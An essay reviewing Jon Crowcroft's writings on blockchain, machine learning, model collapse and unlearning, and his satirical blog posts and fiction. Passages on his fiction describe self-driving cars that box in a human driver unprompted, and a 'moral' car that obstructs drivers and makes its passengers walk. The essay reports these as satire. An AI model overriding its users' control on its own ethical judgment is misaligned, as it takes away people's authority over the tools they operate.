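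Crowcroft is most critical of distributed ledgers, such as the blockchain behind Bitcoin. A ledger of this kind is a permanent record of transactions, "but so is a database", and he sees little in the automatic "smart contracts" that e-commerce didn't already have. A government might want records to last, but he thinks it doesn't need decentralisation or a way to avoid a single trusted party, presumably because it is itself a trusted party. He tells buyers to ask how many transactions the system can handle and how long each takes. Bitcoin manages about seven a second, while card networks handle thousands.

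Crowcroft calls machine learning "just" better statistics with bigger and faster computers, and wants governments to use more of it. He uses the term AI only for what nobody can explain, and asks how a government could ever use such "black boxes". He would ask an "AI peddler" how to interpret the system, how the seller removed bias from the training data, and where the reproducible results are.

These are sensible questions, but the three tests don't lead to them. Machine learning was no slower than what it replaced, and its age was a poor guide to how capable it would become. Researchers had been building neural networks since the 1950s, and the bigger computers that Crowcroft mentions in passing later did much to make them so capable. Governments also adopted machine learning without waiting for explanations. In January 2025 British ministers announced Humphrey, a set of tools for civil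 servants that runs on large language models.

On the internet of things (appliances and sensors that connect to a network), Crowcroft is more interested in safety than in exposing hype. Many systems don't communicate with one another, and he thinks this is right for car brakes and defibrillators. He wants governments to regulate, and buyers to ask how the maker will update the software six to ten years from now. The law has moved in his direction. Since April 2024, British rules have required manufacturers to state how long they will supply security updates, and from December 2027 an EU law will generally require at least five years of them.

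In the syslog post *misled by opportunistic routing…*, Crowcroft (2013) says that messages sent by opportunistic networking, his own speciality, often failed to arrive even when given many days. He contrasts its reliance on chance meetings with the postal service, which carried the messages in Milgram's experiment. The post gathers letters into sacks and sends them along regular routes, and in Darwin's day any ship going the right way would carry them. So Crowcroft proposes another clever scheme for simulation, which would exploit people's Google Maps searches to find out who was about to travel where and make them "unwitting post-people". The alternative, he jokes, is "admitting defeat" and going back to the internet.

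### Small models and model collapse

In *Small data*, Crowcroft and Grossman warned of model collapse, which was then a new idea. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, including Ross Anderson, had named it that May in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023). A model tends to under-represent the rare cases in its training data. A second model trained on its output has fewer rare cases to learn from, and a third trained on the second's output has fewer still, until the output is narrow and full of errors.

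In the *sustAInability* slides, Crowcroft (2024) went further, stating that expanding training data synthetically "would lead to model collapse". Under "What next?" Crowcroft wrote "Winter…", the field's name for a slump in funding and interest, and called the prospect irritating because so many AI tools were useful.

Neither prediction came true. Spending on AI kept rising, and developers now deliberately train models on generated text. They avoid collapse by mixing this text with human writing and keeping only the answers that pass a check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its larger model R1. The small models were far better at mathematics than they had been before this training. Models can still collapse if developers repeatedly train them on unfiltered output.

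Crowcroft's complaint about energy in the same slides has held up better, though he exaggerates when he says that even a 2000-fold cut in electricity and water costs would leave them too high. In November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would double their electricity use by 2030 and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase.

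Crowcroft and Grossman proposed two main alternatives to giant models. One was a federation of many specialised servers, each meeting a particular need. The other was a small personal model that would run on a phone. They also wondered whether personal models could share the work of answering a query without sharing their owners' data.

A year later Grossman wrote in *Beware the duck* that small fine-tuned models could run on a phone, as the two had guessed. By 2025 Apple was shipping a language model of about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on its newer iPhones and letting other companies' apps use it. The technical forecast was right, but the strongest models still run in a few companies' data centres, and Apple decides which model comes with its phones. Personal models have therefore not yet brought the shift in control that Crowcroft usually wants from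 decentralisation.

The talk's forecast about work was much less accurate. Crowcroft and Grossman expected short-term harm to writers, actors and coders but "little change" in the long term. They cited articles that advised programmers to return to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for coding, because code from language models was unreliable. Programmers instead moved away from the site, and by 2025 they were posting about as few questions there as in its first months. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before.

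### Unlearning

Data protection law can oblige a company to erase someone's data, which is difficult if the company has already trained a model on it. In *Systems*, slides for a talk on 29 November, Crowcroft (2023) rejects deleting the item and retraining from scratch ("Obviously not"). He looks instead for a way to make the model unlearn one thing without "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of other things it has learned.

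His first suggestion is differential privacy, which adds carefully measured randomness to training. A training method has differential privacy at level ε if, for any two data sets that differ in one item, the probability of any outcome with one is at most e^ε times its probability with the other. A small ε guarantees in advance that no single item will make much difference, though Crowcroft describes the method as a way to find out whether an item mattered. The added randomness also makes the company's model less accurate.

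He also suggests Shapley values, which measure an item's contribution by averaging the difference it makes over every order in which one could add the items. Calculating them exactly requires training a model on every possible subset of the data. That means more than a million models for only 20 items, so researchers use approximations. His other suggestion, integrated gradients, is a method that normally shows which parts of an input led to a particular output, rather than which training items shaped the model.

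All these methods help decide whether an item's influence is small enough to ignore. If it isn't, the company still has to remove it, and the slides don't explain how.

Making a language model forget material has proved hard. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to do this while keeping the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had only hidden much of the material. Crowcroft was right to treat unlearning as an open engineering problem, and it is still open.

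### The Emergent Property Market

*The Emergent Property Market* is an undated essay on Crowcroft's Cambridge pages that uses fiction to explore the ownership of data and ideas. He wrote it for a competition on science fiction and information law. The title is a pun. The "property market" is the trade in intellectual property, which Crowcroft considers broken because companies pile up patents and fight over trivial differences "rather than actually innovating". An "emergent property" is a behaviour of a complex system that none of its parts has alone. His examples are fireflies that begin to flash in unison and starlings that swirl in flocks. He speculates that a system as complex as the patent market could also change suddenly, and that the idea of property might then disappear.

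In one of Crowcroft's stories, a patent clerk in Zurich notices that new applications read like descriptions of things that already work. Delivery drones have become better forecasters than the Met Office because they need to know the weather to plan their recharging. Self-driving cars surround a human-driven car and hold it at 55 miles an hour, although no programmer told them to. The machines have found these inventions by accident or random search, and the narrator decides that human creativity was largely luck too. The story's logic is that nobody has earned the right to own an invention if nobody is truly inventive. A robot judge then deletes the 90% of law that concerns property and retires.

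Parts of this are an argument. Interacting programs do produce behaviour that nobody designed, and patent law requires an "inventive step", so it would be in difficulty if machines could invent almost anything by routine search. But Crowcroft only imagines that this would lead to the end of property. Fireflies synchronise because each adjusts its flashing to its neighbours', and he offers no comparable mechanism that would lead patent owners to give up their patents. Unlike the robot judge, the UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2023 that only a person can be an inventor under British patent law.

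Later in the story, drones, cars and robot teachers come to a standstill because false labels in their training data have gradually come to outnumber true ones. Companies paid people very little to label the data and can't afford to check the work. This resembles model collapse, except that people rather than models supply the bad data.

In a more serious postscript, Crowcroft imagines a robot eye surgeon that learned from data that human surgeons labelled and patients provided, all for free. The surgeons lose their jobs, the patients lose their say, and neither group gets a share of the value. "This can't be right", he writes. American courts have since considered a similar complaint from authors. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. That September the company agreed to pay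 $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the case.

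## How do the satire and the fiction work?

Crowcroft usually starts a comic piece from a real institution or technical idea and follows its logic until it becomes ridiculous. He likes the flat tone of an official notice and uses a lot of puns, many of which need explaining to anyone outside British universities or computer science. Some pieces also contain a serious argument, but it can be hard to tell which ones.

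### The mathematical seances

*the center for mathematical seances* (Crowcroft, 2019), a single paragraph posted on 15 February, describes a Cambridge institute with the initials CMS. The real CMS is the Centre for Mathematical Sciences, whose central building has a grass roof, so Crowcroft begins by denying that its designers copied the home of the Teletubbies, children's television characters who live under a grassy mound. In his version, the Master of "Duality College" flew the building in as a gift because Cambridge could no longer afford architects. "Duality" is a mathematical term and a pun on Trinity, Crowcroft's old college, with two in place of three. He calls the Master "she", perhaps because Trinity had announced that month that Sally Davies would be the first woman in the post.

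The building came from Miskatonic University in Arkham, which the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft invented. In Lovecraft's story "The Dreams in the Witch House" (1933), a mathematics student at Miskatonic discovers that a witch used geometry to travel through other dimensions. The story makes Miskatonic a fitting source for a department of occult mathematics, though Crowcroft doesn't mention it.

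The institute can pay very low salaries because many of its staff are, "not to mince words, dead for some time". The University and College Union, of which Crowcroft is a member, was balloting on strikes over academic pay that month.

The dead staff are a problem for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic audit of university research, which helps decide how much public money each university gets. Universities submit publications, which the REF calls "outputs", and "impact case studies" showing that research has changed something outside academia. For the audit then in preparation, the research behind a case study had to date from 2000 or later. Pierre de Fermat died in 1665, so work from his lifetime is too old to qualify. Crowcroft credits him with a "first posthumous theorem", a twist on Fermat's Last Theorem, which appeared in print only after his death.

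Crowcroft adds that the dead can't report their work through ORCID or Researchfish. ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number, so that databases don't confuse people with similar names. Researchfish collects reports on what public grants have produced. On his Cambridge pages, Crowcroft explains that his publications actually go from a university database called Symplectic to ORCID, and from there to Researchfish. The joke merges two bureaucracies, since Researchfish is for reporting to funders and universities submit to the REF separately.

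The last target of the satire is the promise that research would rescue the economy. When the post appeared, Britain was due to leave the European Union in six weeks, and ministers aimed to raise research spending to 2.4% of national income. In the post, Alan Turing's work on "quantum ghosting" with the Cambridge physicist Paul Dirac and with Paul Wittgenstein saves the country by making economic models "precognitive". Readers will notice that the choice of Paul Wittgenstein is a joke only if they already know that Turing attended the lectures of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and that Paul was Ludwig's brother, a concert pianist.

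### The robot arm and the nine plots

On 24 February 2008, Crowcroft posted a mock proof and a mock invention, the "faxsignator (TM)". Crowcroft (2008) was tired of receiving faxed documents that he had to sign and fax back, which wasted two sheets of paper. He suggested that a robot arm at the sender's end and a robot glove at his own would be a green and legal alternative. The sender would load the document, and Crowcroft would hear a "ding", put on the glove and sign in the air while the arm copied his movements onto the original.

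He introduced this as a "really really bad idea" that he should patent, "not". A patent would have been hard to get because similar devices already existed. The novelist Margaret Atwood had demonstrated the LongPen, a robot arm for signing books at a distance, two years earlier, and Elisha Gray patented a machine for sending handwriting by wire in 1888. The idea is funny because it keeps the least necessary part of the process, ink on a particular sheet of paper, and builds everything else around it. British law had accepted electronic signatures as evidence since 2000.

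The mock proof finds nine plots in literature by multiplying three characters by three states. Crowcroft takes from Robin Dunbar the idea that human groups roughly triple in size at each level. He also draws on Dunbar's link between the size of a primate's neocortex, the outer part of the brain, and the largest group that primate can maintain, about 40 for chimpanzees and 150 for humans. Each member needs a mental model of all the others, and Crowcroft offers his three states (rational, altruistic and Byzantine) as a simple way to describe such a model.

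Multiplying three by three counts pairs of a character and a state, such as "Gollum, altruistic". Each pair is a situation, but Crowcroft says that a plot changes a state. If one character moves from any state to a different one, there are three characters, three starting states and two possible new states, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 plots, or six if the starting states are already fixed. The other two characters have nine possible combinations of states between them, and including those raises the total from 18 to 162.

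His examples don't fit the model either. Each is a choice between two states: Gollum helps or hinders, Heathcliff loves or hates, and Othello trusts or doesn't. It is hard to say which of Crowcroft's three states would cover Othello's trust. Dunbar's group sizes play no part in the calculation, although nine is one of them. Crowcroft himself dismisses the model at the end of the post, which is fair.

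The middle of the post contains a better idea. A person who does harm for no reason soon runs out of people to harm in a village, but in a city or on Facebook they can get away with it for years by moving to new groups. This is a plausible account of one cause of online abuse, and it doesn't depend on the robot arm's solemn tone or the nine plots.

### Pigeons, cars and an electric keyboard

Crowcroft returned to mock inventions in 2023. In "postman pidge" (4 August), he complains about London's pigeons and noisy delivery drones. He considers shooting both with a slingshot, then building winged drones that burn pigeons as fuel. Finally, he proposes breeding a hawk that looks and navigates like a pigeon but carries more and eats pigeons. He "can see no downsides" to this delivery service, which would be free and quiet but would sometimes leave blood on the mail.

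Crowcroft's plan to rid London of pigeons is a fair parody of how people sell technology, because each proposal solves a problem with the previous one and creates a worse one. The plan ends with London farming pigeons on rooftops, like cattle, to feed the hawks. Network engineers would also recognise an old joke, a 1990 April Fool standard for sending internet traffic by carrier pigeon.

"autonomous vehicles with a moral compass" (31 May) takes the phrase in its title literally. Writers on the ethics of self-driving cars had spent years discussing the trolley problem, in which someone must choose between letting a runaway tram kill several people and diverting it to kill one. Crowcroft answers that a truly moral car would obstruct human drivers because they kill so many people, and would ask its own passengers to get out and walk because driving heats the planet. People would treat such cars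 the way they treat climate protesters and foreigners.

Crowcroft has a point about priorities, since ordinary crashes and pollution do far more harm than rare dilemmas. But the day before, in his post on passport desks, he had called it abhorrent that humans should fit in with a machine. A car that decides its owner should walk is a much more extreme case of this. The joke works because the car's reasons are good, which is also a problem for anyone who wants machines to be both ethical and obedient.

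The most elaborate of these pieces is "The Enigma Variationals" (2 August), whose title combines Elgar's *Enigma Variations* with the German cipher machine that Turing helped to break. In the story, scientists at the "Alan Tuning Institute", a play on the Alan Turing Institute where Crowcroft works, have decoded a mysterious keyboard. Elgar had asked for help from "Curt Yödel", who could offer only a theory that some compositions are finished but wrong and others perfect but unfinished. That is quite a good summary of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel proved that if a computer could list the rules of a system for arithmetic, and those rules never contradict one another, then there are some statements they can neither prove nor disprove.

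Tuning's solution is to turn notes into numbers and try every combination. A player receives a strong electric shock for an ugly sequence and a weaker one if "the direction of travel (gradient)" is promising. Developers train neural networks in a similar way, by measuring the error and adjusting the model in the direction that reduces it. Crowcroft calls the method "voltage scaling", the name of a technique for saving power in computer chips. He writes that the method went out of fashion when the "Muskatonic link" arrived, a name that combines Lovecraft's Miskatonic University with Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company.

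Crowcroft even makes a joke with numbers. He writes the note "doh" as 646F68, the hexadecimal, or "hex", code for those three letters, and warns that this may annoy "the coven".

### Law without lawyers, property without people

Crowcroft's main satire on surveillance is "Real Time Law", an abstract that Gikii (2020) published for that year's workshop. In it, Dominic Cummings, who was the prime minister's chief adviser in 2020, has become prime minister. When a cat virus causes a pandemic in 2025, he transfers the response from the health service's technology unit to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial markets, and Britain survives with "a mere 1 Million dead". The regulator already had experience of "sandboxing, chinese walls" and lockdowns. A regulatory sandbox lets firms try out products under supervision, and a Chinese wall stops information passing between parts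 of a bank, so Crowcroft is treating financial jargon as quarantine measures.

The government then asks the regulator to replace the whole legal system. The new system, called LAW, starts up in June 2026. It watches everybody, measures how each action affects other people's health or wealth, and derives its rules from the results. Crowcroft notes that this combines two of Jeremy Bentham's ideas: utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on overall welfare, and the Panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

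Three months before Gikii published the abstract, Crowcroft had written a blog post defending contact-tracing apps and lost patience with the ethicists who criticised them. In the fiction, the government abolishes "confusing ethics" and the result is a tyranny, so it takes the fear of mission creep more seriously than the blog post did. It doesn't mention that nobody can obey a rule that a computer works out only after seeing the damage, which may be the strongest objection to such a system.

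*The Emergent Property Market*, the story in which machines make patents pointless, has a more literary structure. Crowcroft published it in the journal *Internet Policy Review* on 26 March 2020. Its narrator, possibly the last robot, is writing everything down before turning itself off, and somebody has found the manuscript among the papers of a Professor Drie Stone. The story is about a patent clerk, so the professor's name may allude to Einstein, who was one. "Drie" is Dutch for three, and "Einstein" is German for one stone. The name may also be a pun on dry-stone walls, which mark the edges of properties.

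Crowcroft calls the opening a "transparent" framing device and then spoils it. He begins a joke about a little guy who comes into a shop, then points out that by this date no little guys or shops are left. He also attaches footnotes to single words, as if parodying a nervous academic. The fourth footnote follows "meta", so the text reads "meta4".

### Influences

Crowcroft says he wrote the story in the style of the 1960s science fiction of Cyril Kornbluth, J. G. Ballard and John Brunner, and that any resemblance to their work is luck. Kornbluth died in 1958, but his satires on advertising and mass stupidity are close in spirit to Crowcroft's.

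In a post of 26 June 2023, Crowcroft lists stories in which individual choices redirect a whole society. They include Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, Frank Herbert's *Dune* and Clifford Simak's *City*, in which dogs inherit the Earth and argue about whether humans ever existed. The robot's manuscript has a frame similar to that of *City*. The last item on the list is "Hubbard's Scientology", a real religion included among the novels.

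The list also includes Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, in which the prophet Bokonon founds a religion and tells his followers from the start that it consists of lies. Crowcroft gives readers a similar notice below the blog's title, where he says that everything is true because the internet doesn't exist. His profile also recommends Frank Zappa, whose influence on the blog is harder to trace. In February 2008 Crowcroft wrote that reading music is like "dancing about architecture", a phrase that people often credit to Zappa, though others have a better claim to it.

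British readers may also think of Douglas Adams, who was fond of calm official explanations for absurd events. But the resemblance is the only evidence of influence, since Crowcroft doesn't include Adams in his list or name him as a model for the story.

### Is he serious?

In net.wars' *Learning events* (2021), Wendy Grossman recalls asking Crowcroft, her co-author, "Are we serious?" while they were developing *Leaky by Design*, a paper for the Gikii workshop. She adds that truth and fiction are often hard to separate at Gikii. An audience there expects this, but someone who finds one of Crowcroft's blog posts through a search engine has no warning that it might be fiction.

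A post of 27 February 2008 shows how hard it can be to separate Crowcroft's jokes from his serious points. He offers an evolutionary reason for the cliché that lost male drivers won't ask the way. He suggests that hunters search a small area thoroughly, make a long jump and search again, so stopping to ask would interrupt the algorithm. He tells readers not to assume that he believes in biological determinism, then asks, apparently in earnest, whether strangers are more helpful in places of a certain size. The search pattern is real and is called a Lévy walk, but Crowcroft wrongly says that the lengths of the jumps follow an exponential distribution, which would make very long jumps much too rare, and it is impossible to say whether this error is part of the joke.

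Crowcroft sometimes gives a serious argument a silly title. In July 2023, he used a riddle, asking why the design of the internet is like climate engineering and bicycle helmet laws. His answer is that a quick fix can get in the way of a better one. If engineers had built expensive error correction into every link of the early internet, they might never have moved to the simpler design that prevailed. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could slow the switch to solar power. He also says statistics "conclusively show" that compulsory helmets put people off cycling, which researchers still dispute, but the argument deserves a better title. His claim that World War III had begun has the opposite problem, because the idea is silly but he gave no sign that he was joking.

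The in-jokes are a simpler problem. "The 9^H^H 10 immutable laws of Gikii" (14 June 2023) is nearly unreadable without a guide, starting with the title, where ^H is what old terminals displayed when someone pressed backspace. One law is "Belief in the Blockchain is Immutable", which is funny if you know a blockchain's records are supposed to be unchangeable. Another is that the umlaut is not a hesitant football hooligan (an "um, lout"). Readers can enjoy the dead mathematicians without catching every reference, but these laws contain little besides in-jokes.

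### Remarks that others passed on

Some of Crowcroft's jokes have spread by word of mouth. Around the end of 2010, the Cambridge computer scientist Quentin Stafford-Fraser wrote on his blog, Status-Q, that his friend Crowcroft had told him "On the Internet, everyone now knows you have a dog". The joke reverses a 1993 *New Yorker* cartoon in which one dog tells another that on the internet nobody knows you're a dog. It describes how the web went from anonymity to oversharing. Stafford-Fraser took it as a hint to write less about his spaniel, Tilly, but then calculated how far she had run that year.

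In October 2012, John Naughton, a technology columnist who also works in Cambridge, quoted a warning from Crowcroft's Facebook page on his own blog, Memex. Crowcroft had warned that every Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists, came with remote login switched on and the same default password. Someone had already hacked a "famous professor" in his department, who he said deserved it. Naughton, who had just ordered a new Raspberry Pi, wrote "Noted!" and added that the victim was not Crowcroft.

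Both men were part of Crowcroft's Cambridge circle, and neither remark came from his blog, so the remarks are little evidence of how many people read it. But the warning was sound. Raspberry Pi's makers switched off remote login by default in 2016 and removed the standard username and password in 2022.
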